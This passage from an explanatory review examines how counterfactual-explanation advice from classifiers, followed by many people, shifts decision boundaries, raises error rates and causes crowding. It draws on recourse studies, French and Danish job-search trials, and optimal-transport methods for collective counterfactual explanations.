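Altmeyer and colleagues tried three ways to reduce these changes, all of which send people further past the boundary. The simplest is to require a higher score than the classifier does. For the applicant who scores 7 and needs 10, aiming for 11 would raise the straight-line distance from 3 to 4. The second, called ClaPROAR, adds a penalty for features that the present classifier would fit poorly if the person counted as a success. The third is the gravitational penalty described earlier, which pulls everyone towards the average accepted person.

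On the artificial data with overlapping groups, all three worked at least as well as the latent-space methods. ClaPROAR limited changes in the data especially well, although the researchers had designed it to protect the classifier. Combining any of the three with latent-space search reduced the changes further, in some cases until they were no longer statistically significant.

The benefits were smaller on real data. ClaPROAR limited the performance loss for house prices and for one of the two credit datasets, but most of the other differences were weak. The researchers suggest this may be because fewer people had followed the advice. In earlier runs with more followers, their strategies had shown a clearer advantage.

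All three strategies demand more effort from the people who follow the advice to spare others the consequences, and Altmeyer and colleagues do not say how to balance that effort against those consequences. The order in which people receive advice also matters, because early followers can benefit before the classifier changes. In the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, which includes the 2023 study, Altmeyer (2026) proposes that "first come, first serve" is not an optimal policy for providing recourse.

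### Which way the boundary moves

In the simulations of Altmeyer and colleagues, the decision boundary moved towards the rejected people, so acceptance became easier over time. In the examples of König and colleagues, the retrained classifier rejected people who had followed the advice. The results differ mainly because the two studies label these people differently in the new data.

In the degree example, where followers made up 20% of the data, the qualified share of people with degrees fell to 43% because the company recorded how good the followers really were. If it had recorded every follower as a success, the share would have risen to (0.22 + 0.20) / 0.60, or 70%, and the company would have become more confident in graduates.

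Altmeyer and colleagues label everyone who followed the advice as a success, which they list as a limitation of their study. The falling F-scores reflect this labelling. Previously rejected applicants with borderline features now count as good borrowers, so the classifier learns to accept others like them. If those borrowers default more often, the bank bears the cost. The simulation does not model repayment, so it cannot show whether sending people further past the boundary makes them better borrowers.

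A decision-maker can make the same mistake by using its own decisions as data. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, analyse a college that trains each year's classifier partly on earlier applicants, labelled according to whether the classifier accepted them. In their example, the college starts with four records, two of them labelled as qualified. Four new applicants improve their features, and the classifier accepts them all, so all four are labelled as qualified although only three are. Staff label two more people, one as qualified and one as unqualified. The share of records labelled as qualified has now risen from 50% to 70% (seven of ten), and the next classifier is more likely to accept applicants.

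Xie and Zhang prove that in their model the expected acceptance rate rises every round. If staff label too few people relative to the number the classifier labels, the rate approaches 100%. The share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall, even though every change applicants make in the model is a real improvement. As standards loosen, fewer people need to improve, and the improvements they need are smaller.

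Fixed places add another possibility, because the cut-off can rise even when the scoring rule stays the same, as it does in Jabbari's model. The studies therefore describe different situations:

| What happens after people follow the advice | Effect on later applicants | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The new data count every follower as a success | Acceptance gets easier | Altmeyer and colleagues |
| The new data include the classifier's own decisions | Acceptance gets easier | Xie and Zhang |
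| The new data contain true outcomes, and followers do worse than their lookalikes | Acceptance gets harder for people with the advised features | König and colleagues |
| The new data contain true outcomes, and followers do as well as their lookalikes | No change | König and colleagues |
| The scoring rule stays the same, but places are fixed | The cut-off rises | Jabbari |

A real lender could go through several of these. It learns whether borrowers repay only after it has lent to them, which may take years. If it treats recent approvals as successes in the meantime, its standards may loosen at first and tighten once the defaults appear.

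### More mistakes, even when people improve

Advice can also make a classifier less accurate without retraining. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares how often a classifier is wrong before and after people follow advice that takes them to its decision boundary. At one extreme, the compliant case, followers become as likely to be qualified as others with their new features. At the other, the defiant case, their features change but their chance of being qualified does not.

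One might expect advice to be harmless in the compliant case. But consider a rejected applicant with a 10% chance of repaying. The bank's decision to refuse her has a 10% chance of being wrong. She improves until she reaches the boundary, where her chance of repaying is 50%, and the bank accepts her. That decision has a 50% chance of being wrong. Let m be the share of the population that follows the advice, and q the share of these followers who were qualified to begin with. For the best possible classifier, the paper's result amounts to an increase in the error rate of

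m · (1/2 − q) in the compliant case and m · (1 − 2q) in the defiant case.

The error rate always increases twice as much in the defiant case as in the compliant case. An accurate classifier rejects mostly unqualified people, so q is below one half and both increases are positive. In an example with two equally large groups that have bell-shaped distributions, the error rate rises from about 12%, which the paper rounds to 0.1, to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case.

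Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and suggest that explanations should help people contest decisions instead. But they judge harm by the error rate, which is a strict standard. In the compliant case of the same example, the share of the whole population that is qualified rises from 50% to about 69%. The bank makes more mistakes because many people who used to be clearly unqualified are now borderline. Whether this is harmful depends on what a default costs the bank and the borrower, and on the value of the improvement itself, which the error rate doesn't measure.

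The compliant case also shows that advice can remain valid while decisions become less accurate. Followers in this case are just like others with the same features, so retraining would not move the boundary, but the bank makes more mistakes than before.

In experiments where all followers truly improved, error rates rose for all ten classifiers on two of three artificial datasets. On one of these two, they rose from 3–13% to 22–33%. On the third dataset, in which one group forms a ring around the other, error rates mostly changed little. One linear classifier's error rate fell there from 52% to 36%, because a straight line separates rings so poorly that the classifier's advice often sent people deep into the qualified group.

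Results on real data were broadly similar, with more exceptions. On census records, the method of Wachter and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear classifier from 21% to 30% but lowered that of a classifier built from many decision trees from 15% to 5%. On a credit dataset where only 7% of people belonged to the unfavourable class, the results varied too much to support a conclusion. The researchers had to use another model to estimate outcomes for people who followed the advice, since nobody knows how these people would have fared with different features.

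### A lender that plans for the followers

A bank that expects people to follow its advice can raise its cut-off to allow for this. Suppose it wants to lend to everyone who would score at least 600 without advice, and it knows that people will follow advice if they need no more than 50 extra points. It can announce a cut-off of 650. People who start between 600 and 650 raise their scores and get loans. Those who start below 600 would need more than 50 points and don't try, so the bank lends to the same people it would have chosen without giving advice.

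Fokkema and colleagues show that, in the defiant case, a lender that can shift its boundary in this way has the same error rate as if it had offered no recourse. The borrowers between 600 and 650 have made an effort that changes nothing, and the bank has paid to run an advice service. In the compliant case, the bank can gain because these borrowers become safer before it lends to them. In both cases, the people below 600, for whom the advice was supposedly meant, still do not get a loan.

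### When the crowd moves the rule on purpose

Followers can change a classifier by accident, but a group can also try to change it deliberately. *Online Algorithmic Recourse by Collective Action* (Creager and Zemel, 2021) describes a school district with two neighbourhoods and two high schools. A classifier uses the records of past students to assign each pupil to the school where it predicts the pupil will do better. One neighbourhood has better sports facilities, so its children do more activities outside class. Most of these children go to the first school, and the classifier treats such activities as a sign that a pupil will succeed there.

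The first school also offers more advanced courses. Ambitious pupils from the other neighbourhood want to take these courses, but the classifier sends them to the second school because they do too few activities. Individual advice would tell each of them to take up more activities. Creager and Zemel propose that students at the first school could help by under-reporting their activities. When the district retrains the classifier on their records, activities no longer predict success there, and next year's pupils from the other neighbourhood have a better chance of getting in.

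The students can do this because they are already known to have succeeded. When they report fewer activities, the new data include successful students who resemble those the classifier used to reject. People who follow ordinary advice, by contrast, had been rejected and then take on the features of successful people, which can make those features less reliable signs of success.

To find the best joint action, Creager and Zemel solve one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem predicts which classifier the district would get from any set of altered records. The outer problem chooses the alterations, each below a fixed size, so that this classifier gives a particular person the desired result. They tested this with a classifier that assigns each case to the group whose average is nearest. If two groups average 0 and 10 on some feature, the boundary lies at 5. If every member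 of both groups moves down by 1, the boundary shifts to 4, and someone who stays at 4.2 is now on the other side of it.

The tests used 60,000 images of handwritten digits and measurements of 150 flowers. For any limit on the size of each change, joint action brought the classifier closer to the desired result than a change by the person alone. This comparison favours the group because it limits each participant's effort but not the total. In the flower test, the group could change up to 150 records, while the person alone could change only one. Creager and Zemel present the tests as a proof of concept. They involve no real people and assume that the group knows how the classifier learns.

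The school example also depends on false reports, which the district might detect, and on students who gain nothing themselves. Other groups may want something different from the same classifier. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups that each try to make a classifier associate certain features with a chosen result. Each group's success depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree.

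## What happens when real advice reaches many people

None of the studies of overcrowding described so far observed real applicants acting on a lender's advice. The nearest evidence about real people comes from experiments on how they use counterfactual explanations and from large trials of job-search help. In two of these trials, researchers randomly varied how many people in each area received help and measured how its value changed when more people got it. Neither trial involved a classifier's decision boundary.

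### How closely people follow a counterfactual explanation

Researchers have rarely tested counterfactual methods on the people who would use them. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, which found that only 21% of studies had evaluated their method with users and 7% had compared different methods in user tests.

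In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) paid people online to play career counsellors for imaginary students who had been refused an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. Participants read an explanation of the refusal and chose up to four courses for the student, each of which added a star. A hidden logistic regression then accepted or rejected the improved application. Participants had to get the student accepted quickly, because the student was struggling to pay the rent. They earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and 1 cent for one that took three.

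The first experiment compared a counterfactual explanation, which gave a set of star ratings that would have been accepted, with a list of the three most important skills in order. The researchers varied the course timetable, which neither the classifier nor the explanation took into account. In some tasks, the student could finish the courses implied by the counterfactual in two semesters. In others, those courses took three semesters, although a different combination would have worked in two.

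Two further experiments, each with about 100 people, compared the ranked list with a bar chart of each skill's importance and with a pair of counterfactuals. The second figure in each cell of the table is for the ranked list.

| Explanation compared with the ranked list | Students accepted | Semesters needed, helpful timetable | Semesters needed, unhelpful timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% and 77.2% | 2.00 and 2.08 | 2.90 and 2.47 |
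| Bar chart | 81.0% and 79.2% | 2.09 and 2.06 | 2.62 and 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% and 72.3% | 2.00 and 2.01 | 2.95 and 2.36 |

A single counterfactual got no more students accepted than the list did, but two counterfactuals got more accepted. Both versions led to slower plans when the timetable was unhelpful. When the timetable suited only one of the two counterfactuals, participants tended to pick that one. About three quarters of participants preferred counterfactuals to the list, mostly because the counterfactuals were more specific.

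The researchers designed the unhelpful timetables to make the counterfactual slow, so the experiments show that this can happen but not how often. Upadhyay and colleagues consider these timetables the more realistic case, because no algorithm has information about everything that matters in a person's life.

The great majority of participants closely followed the counterfactual, which is the most relevant finding for overcrowding. With the unhelpful timetable, roughly nine in ten successful plans included the extra semester. About a fifth of all plans failed, and these must have departed from the advice, because anyone who chose exactly the courses it implied would have succeeded. People who saw the list used a wider range of strategies. Some concentrated on the top skill, while others spread their courses across several skills or built on what the student already had. If a lender sent lists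 instead of counterfactuals, its applicants might therefore make more varied changes, but more of them might miss the cut-off.

These participants spent a few minutes planning for a fictional person, whereas a real borrower might have to save for a year. The experiments suggest that people who decide to act will aim for the target they are given, but don't indicate how many people will decide to act.

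### Job counselling for French graduates

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied a French programme for unemployed graduates. Private agencies gave each participant a dedicated caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week. The government paid the agencies up to €2,100 per person, most of it only if the person found a lasting job and kept it. People were eligible if they were under 30, had at least a two-year degree and had spent at least six months unemployed or underemployed.

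A standard trial would compare people who were offered counselling with others in the same town who were not. If the first group simply took jobs from the second, the programme would look successful although it had created no jobs. Crépon and colleagues describe this possibility as "a game of musical chairs among unemployed workers". To detect it, they sorted 235 local areas into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible people to be offered counselling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then chose the individuals at random.

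Only 35% of the people offered the programme enrolled. Among those who did not already have a job, 43% did. Of the people who didn't enrol, 46% said they had started a job or were about to, and about 17% thought the programme useless or too time-consuming.

The main results concern 11,806 people who were not working at the start. After eight months, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas without one. But people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas with no programme. The offer therefore improved a person's chances by only about 0.4 points compared with having no programme, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence for the 2.1-point loss is fairly weak, as it was significant only at the 10% level. By 12 months, people with and without an offer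 were equally likely to have a stable job.

Those who enrolled did better than these averages suggest. Assuming that the extra competition hurt everyone equally, Crépon and colleagues estimate that enrolling raised the chance of a stable job after eight months by 3.6 percentage points compared with areas without the programme. People who turned down an offer faced the same extra competition as people who never received one, and the harm to them cancelled out most of the gain for the group as a whole.

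Crépon and colleagues found clear losses only among people without an offer who lived in areas of high unemployment and were looking for work after the 2008 recession had begun. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies, puts the loss in the most competitive job markets at 7.7 points in its 2013 summary, *Job Placement and Displacement*. This pattern fits the premise that advice harms others only when the favourable outcome is scarce. Less expectedly, the losses were significant for men but not for women, and the researchers had no firm explanation.

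The experiment could not show that the losses grew as more people received offers. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of them who received an offer from 25% to 75% raised the share among all young job seekers by less than 10 percentage points. Fewer than half of those who received an offer enrolled. The trial is therefore better evidence that helping some people can harm others than of how the harm changes with the number of people helped.

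### Online advice for Danish job seekers

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) studied advice that was closer to recourse, because a computer produced it separately for each person. The trial covered all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark on 17 March 2019. They had to log in every week to the public job website, where each kept a list of occupations they were interested in.

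The researchers added a panel to the website that could show two kinds of advice. The first was the number of vacancies within 50 kilometres in the occupations on the person's list. The second recommended up to three further occupations. The program picked one occupation from the list and looked up the jobs that unemployed people from that occupation had most often moved into between 2013 and 2016. A canteen manager, for example, might see a suggestion to consider working as a chef. Some people saw one kind of advice, some saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the website.

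In 10 of Denmark's 98 municipalities, nobody received advice. In 44 others, each person had a 60% chance of receiving it, and in the remaining 44, a 90% chance. Since people also look for work in neighbouring municipalities, the researchers calculated, for each person, the share of job seekers in their own and bordering municipalities who received advice. This share ranged from 10% to 91%.

In areas where the share of people the researchers advised was below 50%, those who received one of the two kinds of advice worked about 9.5% more hours over the next year than the control group and earned about 8.5% more. Those who received both kinds gained slightly less. The gains were much smaller where the share was between 50% and 75%, and disappeared above 75%. The areas do not seem to have differed beforehand, since among people who had been unemployed a year before the trial, earnings were not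 significantly related to the share later advised in their area.

Altmann and colleagues also fitted a straight line relating this share to earnings. The table is based on their estimates for job recommendations and the assumption that people without advice neither gained nor lost. Gains are percentages of average yearly earnings, compared with nobody receiving advice.

| Share of job seekers who receive advice | Gain for each person with advice | Average gain across all job seekers |
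|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 75% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On these figures, job seekers as a group gain most when about half of them receive advice. Beyond that point, advising one more person harms the others more than it helps that person. The true relationship may not be a straight line, and the last row goes beyond the range of the data.

Advice helped some people more than others. Where few people received it, job recommendations raised working hours about four times as much for people whose chosen occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for others. The vacancy counts helped people more if they had been unemployed for longer. Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice to the people it helps most and keeping the total number of recipients small.

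### Did the advice cause crowding?

Altmann and colleagues conclude that the gains disappeared because people with similar lists received similar advice and then competed for the same jobs. Their records of job applications partly support this. They estimate that when hardly anyone else received advice, advised job seekers applied to occupations with about half as many applications per vacancy as those the control group chose. As more people received advice, this advantage shrank and eventually reversed.

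However, it shrank mainly because the control group faced less competition. The estimates imply that if the share of people with advice rose from zero to 100%, those people would face only 8% to 35% more applications per vacancy, depending on the kind of advice. The records also cover whole occupations, not individual vacancies, so they cannot show how many people applied for the same job.

People's behaviour also changed surprisingly little. Recommendations raised the share of applications going to the recommended occupations from 26.5% to about 27.1%. It is hard to see how such a small shift could raise earnings by more than 8%, or cause enough crowding to cancel the gain. Part of the explanation may be that the records miss much of people's job search, because benefit rules require them to register only about two applications a week. The trial gives good evidence that advice became less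 valuable as more people received it, but weaker evidence about why.

### Who loses

In France, the losses fell on people who were not offered counselling. In Denmark, people who received no advice did not lose and may have gained slightly, while those who received it reduced one another's gains.

The two programmes probably affected competition for jobs in different ways. French counsellors helped people with their CVs and encouraged them to keep looking, but did not put them in touch with significantly more employers. Participants probably became stronger competitors for jobs they would have applied for anyway, at the expense of others who wanted the same jobs. The Danish advice changed where people applied. Those who followed it left some jobs to people without advice and competed with one another for other jobs.

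The earlier example of the bank with 100 loans showed both patterns. Applicants who followed the advice and aimed above the old cut-off displaced existing borrowers, as in France, while a large group that aimed only for the cut-off mostly competed with one another, as in Denmark.

A lender that compared people who followed its advice with people who didn't could therefore overestimate or underestimate the advice's benefit. In France, such a comparison exaggerated the benefit of counselling because it counted the harm to others as a gain for participants. In Denmark, a comparison that ignored local differences found only small effects, and no significant effect of job recommendations after a year. It missed a large benefit in places where few people received advice.

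Other studies of job-search help and training have had mixed results. Crépon and colleagues cite an evaluation of a British programme for unemployed young people that found no significant effect on those who were not eligible. They also cite a study of training in France, which benefited each trainee less as more people were trained, and a Danish study with signs of substantial harm to people outside the programme. They caution that the share of people helped in each area was not random in such studies, so areas with more participants may have differed in other ways. Altmann and colleagues cite a more recent French trial that encouraged job seekers to use a website with personalised advice and found no effect on employment.

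### From job advice to recourse

The program computed the Danish recommendations in a similar way to recourse. It treated each person separately, without considering how many others were receiving the same suggestion. It also used the paths of people who had succeeded in the past, much as FACE directs applicants towards the records of people whom the classifier accepts. But nobody told the job seekers that a particular change would get them a job, so the trial cannot show how often such a promise would fail.

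Job seekers can also change plans more easily than borrowers. Someone who finds too many applicants for kitchen jobs can apply elsewhere the following week. In the Danish trial, the differences in competition were smaller over 12 months than over the first four weeks, perhaps because people had adjusted. A borrower who has spent a year saving towards a cut-off cannot get that year back, so crowding could harm her more.

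However, fewer people may follow recourse advice. Only about a third of the French graduates offered free counselling took it up, and saving £3,000 is much harder. Low uptake would reduce crowding among those who follow the advice, but it would not necessarily protect everyone else. In France, people who were not offered counselling appear to have lost out even though most of those who were offered it did not enrol.

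Neither trial tested retraining. Employers may have changed how they judged applicants as more people received help, but the researchers did not measure this. To study retraining in lending, a bank would have to send advice to different shares of rejected applicants in different regions, retrain a separate classifier for each region and follow the borrowers until they repaid or defaulted. Each region would also need its own loan budget, because if regions shared one, advice in one region could leave fewer loans for another, and the comparison would miss part of the harm.

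## Computing advice for the whole group at once

The Danish job website calculated its recommendations one person at a time, and they lost their value as more people received them. A lender or job centre could calculate all its recommendations together, so that it knows where everyone is heading before it advises anyone. Ehyaei and colleagues call such advice collective counterfactual explanations. They released their method in February 2024 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2025. Both versions choose destinations for all rejected people at once and try to limit crowding as well as effort.

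### Two people and two jobs

Suppose Anna and Ben are looking for work, and there is one vacancy for a clerk and one for a bookkeeper. The table shows how much effort each of them would need to qualify.

| | Clerk | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 |

A program that advises Anna and Ben separately recommends that both train as clerks. One of them fails to get the job, and the bookkeeper's job stays empty. A program that has to fill both jobs compares the total effort of the two possible assignments. The total is 6 if Anna becomes the clerk and Ben the bookkeeper, and 3 the other way round, so the program makes Anna the bookkeeper. Training as a bookkeeper instead of a clerk takes her 1 more unit of effort, while it would take Ben 4 more.

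With 20 people and 20 jobs, there are more than two quintillion possible assignments. Optimal transport theory provides ways to find the lowest-cost one without comparing them all. The theory dates back to 1781, when Gaspard Monge studied how to move soil for fortifications at the lowest cost. *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi, 2024) applies it to recourse, with rejected people in place of the soil and the accepted region in place of the building site.

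### How the 2025 version penalises crowding

The program in the example can count two vacancies, but a bank has no list of vacancies for each combination of income and savings. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore use the people already accepted as a guide. They assume that numbers match resources in equilibrium, so a region with four times as many accepted people as another should have four times the resources.

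Suppose the accepted people are 800 programmers and 200 nurses, and 100 rejected people are about to retrain. If 80 become programmers and 20 become nurses, the totals rise to 880 and 220, and the ratio stays at four to one. If all 100 become nurses, 300 nurses share what used to support 200.

The 2025 method looks for a map T, which gives each rejected person x a destination T(x) in the accepted region. It minimises

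(average of c(x, T(x))^q)^(1/q) + λ · D(followers' destinations, accepted people).

The first part measures effort. It is the ordinary average of people's efforts when q is 1, and a larger q gives more weight to people who have to make a large effort. With q = 2, for example, efforts of 1 and 3 give 2.24, while two efforts of 2 still give 2.

D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For each region, the program squares the difference between the region's share of followers and its share of accepted people, divides by the share of accepted people, and then adds up the results across regions. With accepted people split 80/20 between programming and nursing, the penalty is as follows.

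| Followers who become nurses | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.3²/0.8 + 0.3²/0.2 | 0.5625 |
| 20% | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.2²/0.8 + 0.2²/0.2 | 0.25 |

Crowding a small region adds more to the penalty than crowding a large one. If everyone became a programmer, the penalty would be 0.25, which is less than the penalty for an even split.

The weight λ determines how much extra effort the plan will require from followers to reduce crowding. For example, if each follower needs an effort of 1 to become a nurse and 2 to become a programmer, and q is 1, the best plan depends on λ.

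| λ | Followers who become nurses | Average effort | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 100% | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.40 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 28% | 1.72 | 0.04 |

When λ is low, the program's advice is the same as if it were computed for each person separately. As λ rises, more people train as programmers and the average effort increases. This penalty spreads people out, unlike the gravitational penalty described earlier, which pulls everyone towards a single point.

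### How the 2024 version differed

The first version sent people only to a band just inside the accepted region. The band had to contain a chosen share of the population, δ, and followers had to be distributed across it exactly as the people already there were. In the earlier bank example, applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 0.9. If δ is 5%, the band runs from 0.9 to 0.95, and the program spreads followers evenly across it.

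The 2025 version compares followers with the whole accepted population, which in this example extends to a score of 1. It also allows an inexact match if that saves enough effort. With a high λ, it may therefore send some people much further past the cut-off than the first version would.

Ehyaei and colleagues wanted the band to draw people away from the sparsely populated area near the boundary and be wide enough to absorb them without much disturbance. They had no rule for choosing δ. That would require a model of how crowding changes the cost of moving, which they left to later work. The 2025 equilibrium argument gives a reason for the shape of the target, but the lender still has to choose λ.

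The 2024 experiments used only artificial data. Each population had two features and formed two bell-shaped clusters, which the researchers divided with a straight, wavy or circular boundary. They drew 100 rejected people and 100 possible destinations, with δ set to 20%. They also tried a softer version with an adjustable weight on matching the band. With no weight, the advice resembled ordinary counterfactual explanations. As they raised the weight to 1, followers matched the band more closely but had to make more effort. The researchers said they used only artificial examples because they could report only the extra effort compared with ordinary advice. The experiments therefore did not measure how much people benefit from less crowding.

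### From a map to a plan

A map gives each person one destination, so it cannot always produce the desired split. For example, it cannot divide three equally important people evenly between two regions. Leonid Kantorovich solved this problem in 1942 by replacing the map with a plan, which can divide a person between destinations. A plan can be pictured as a table with a row for each rejected person and a column for each destination. In the example, the third person's row would have 50% in each region's column.

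The 2024 version draws each person's advice at random from that person's row, so two people with identical records can receive different advice. Yet Ehyaei and colleagues list similar treatment of similar people among the method's advantages, relying on a theorem that the destination changes only slightly when a person's features change slightly. The theorem requires features that vary continuously and certain conditions on the costs. If 50 applicants have the same income band, the same number of credit cards and no savings, the program can spread them out only by giving them different advice.

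The 2025 version relaxes the problem further. The rows no longer have to add up exactly to the rejected population, and the objective becomes

(average of c^q)^(1/q) + λ₁ · D₁(row totals, rejected people) + λ₂ · D₂(column totals, accepted people).

The additional term lets the program give less weight to people whose moves would be very difficult, and λ₁ sets the penalty for doing so. This is called unbalanced optimal transport, and it makes the problem easier to solve. But if the bank turns the row of a person with reduced weight into advice and she follows it, more people will arrive at her destination than the plan allowed for.

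The program uses projected gradient descent. In each repetition, it takes one gradient step and then corrects any table entry that breaks a constraint, for instance by becoming negative. With m rejected people, n accepted people and T repetitions, the running time is proportional to T × m × n. For 900 rejected and 100 accepted people, the table has 90,000 entries, so 1,000 repetitions require 90 million adjustments. If both groups double in size, each repetition takes four times as long.

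If the program instead measures crowding with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it can use Sinkhorn's algorithm. The algorithm starts with a table that favours easy moves, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until their totals are right, or nearly right in the relaxed problem. It also needs a smoothing parameter. A larger value makes the calculation faster and more stable, but makes the advice less definite. In the example of the two jobs, Anna's chance of being sent to bookkeeping is 82% with a smoothing parameter of 1 and 99.8% with a parameter of 0.25.

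### Using the finished plan

Once the program has computed the plan, the bank can look up each person's advice in the table without solving another problem. Ehyaei and colleagues say this takes much less computation than methods that search separately for each person. New applicants have no row in the table, so the bank needs an approximate map that also works for people outside the original calculation. If many new applicants arrive, they change the crowd, and the bank would have to compute the plan again.

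The bank also has to rule out impossible changes. According to the 2024 paper, it can assign them a prohibitive cost or add constraints. With added constraints, a solution exists only if at least one plan satisfies all of them. Suppose 80% of accepted applicants are over 40 and 80% of rejected ones are under 40. Since nobody can change their age, no plan can make the followers match the accepted population exactly. A soft penalty avoids this problem because the program can return the closest match available.

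Collective advice may also reveal less about the classifier. An applicant who learns from an ordinary explanation that the nearest accepted point is 3 units away can infer that the classifier rejects everyone less than 3 units from her. A competitor who gathered enough such explanations could reconstruct the decision boundary. Ehyaei and colleagues argue that this is harder with collective advice, because the point recommended to each person also depends on the rest of the population.

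Both versions can add a timetable. If effort is the squared distance, the person moves in a straight line at a constant speed, so someone going from (5, 5) to (7, 9) should be at (6, 7) halfway through. The 2025 version calculates these intermediate steps for the whole group, to try to avoid crowds along the way too. Straight-line steps suit savings better than qualifications, because a half-finished degree may not help an application.

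### Experiments with real records

For the 2025 version, Ehyaei and colleagues used three datasets of real records and an artificial one:

- Adult, which contains American census records about income
- COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended
- HELOC, which contains applications for credit secured on a home
- Moons, an artificial dataset in which the two groups form interlocking crescents

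They compared their method with six others, including the original method of Wachter and colleagues and ROAR, the robust method of Upadhyay and colleagues, which they left out of the HELOC comparison. Two more, CLUE and C-CHVAE, are latent-space methods. The last two were Growing Spheres, which samples points at increasing distances from the person until it finds one that the classifier accepts, and FOCUS, which handles classifiers built from decision trees.

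Ehyaei and colleagues measured the cost of recourse, the cost of competition and the total of the two. They conclude that their method has advantages over existing ones, particularly in serving collective objectives. This is unsurprising, since none of the other six methods takes into account where anyone else is going. Their method should therefore do best on the cost of competition, and its advantage in the total depends on how much weight that cost gets relative to effort.

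None of these datasets records what happened to people who acted on advice and then competed with one another. The harm from competition therefore has to be estimated with a model, and the results are informative about real competition only if the model describes it well. The model does not count places, it takes accepted people as a sign of resources, and it assumes that people will follow the plan. These three features need closer examination.

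### Spreading people out does not add places

The bank in the earlier example has 100 loans for 1,000 people. Here, it reallocates all the loans after a year, and the 100 rejected people who scored between 0.8 and 0.9 follow its advice. The table shows what happens depending on where the advice sends them.

| Where the bank sends the 100 followers | Average rise in score | Followers who get a loan | Existing borrowers who lose theirs |
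|---|---|---|---|
| All to 0.9, as separate advice would | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly between 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.075 | 33 | 33 |
| Evenly between 0.9 and 1 | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
| All to 0.95 | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |

When the followers are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, they match the accepted population exactly, so the crowding penalty is zero. Half of them still fail, and every follower who succeeds displaces an existing borrower. If the bank told all of them to aim for 0.95, the same number would succeed for the same average effort.

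The penalty also doesn't depend on how many people follow the advice, because it compares shares of the two groups and not their sizes. If all 900 rejected people spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the penalty would still be zero, even though 810 of them would not get a loan.

Spreading people out helps if different regions have separate places and some of those places are empty. Suppose 800 programmers and 200 nurses already have jobs, and employers have room for 880 programmers and 220 nurses in total. If the 100 followers split 80/20 between programming and nursing, all of them can find work. If they all become nurses, there are jobs for only 20 of them, and 80 programming jobs stay empty. But if employers have room for only 800 programmers and 200 nurses, there are no empty jobs to fill, however the followers split.

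In 2024, Ehyaei and colleagues wrote that they widened the target so that people who moved there would face no competition for limited resources. The 2025 version aims only to keep the population near equilibrium, where competition is equally strong everywhere. When 100 people join the 1,000 programmers and nurses in the right proportions, resources per person still fall by 9% in both occupations. This may be fairer than a fall of a third for nurses alone, but people already in both occupations still lose resources.

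### Whether accepted people show where the resources are

The accepted population reflects past decisions as well as resources. If a bank rarely lent to self-employed people, few of them will be among its accepted customers, even if many could have repaid. The crowding penalty would then steer new applicants away from self-employment.

Growing occupations create a similar problem. Suppose only 1% of accepted people work in a new field that now has many vacancies. If the job centre sent half its clients there, the penalty would be about 24, six times the penalty for sending everyone into nursing in the earlier example. A shrinking occupation with many workers and few openings would look attractive.

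Ehyaei and colleagues suggest trusting the present distribution because an area may be empty when social structures or costs that the adviser cannot see have already kept people away, so advice to go there would serve people badly. In an appendix, they develop this into a model in which people choose where to go partly for benefits that only they know. Each person moves more often to states that offer a better balance of benefit and effort, so the adviser can infer some of the benefits from where people move.

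To use that model properly, the adviser would need to follow people over time and record their moves. The researchers acknowledge this and propose using the current distribution instead, assuming the population is stable. That assumption is weakest when an economy is changing or a large group is about to act on new advice.

Some settings may have better information. For example, a job centre with vacancy counts like those on the Danish website could compare its clients' destinations with vacancies instead of current employment. The rest of the calculation would stay the same.

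### Why Anna might ignore her advice

Some people who follow collective advice have to make more effort than they would if others were not competing. Anna can qualify as a clerk with 1 unit of effort, but under the plan she becomes a bookkeeper, which takes 2 units. Suppose either job is worth V to her and that she and Ben would have equal chances if both applied to be the clerk. She gains V − 2 if she follows the plan and can expect V/2 − 1 if she ignores it. If she knows Ben will apply for the clerk's job, following the plan is better for her when V is greater than 2.

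In a large group, one person's choice hardly affects anyone's chances, so this reason to cooperate disappears. Suppose the plan sends 80 people into programming, which takes an effort of 2, and 20 into nursing, which takes an effort of 1, and the two occupations then offer equally good prospects. Each of the 80 would do better to become a nurse, because nursing takes less effort and one extra nurse barely changes the prospects there. If all 80 do this, the job centre ends up with 100 new nurses, the same result as advising each person separately. If the 80 instead find their advice too demanding and do nothing, the result is almost as lopsided, because everyone who follows the advice becomes a nurse.

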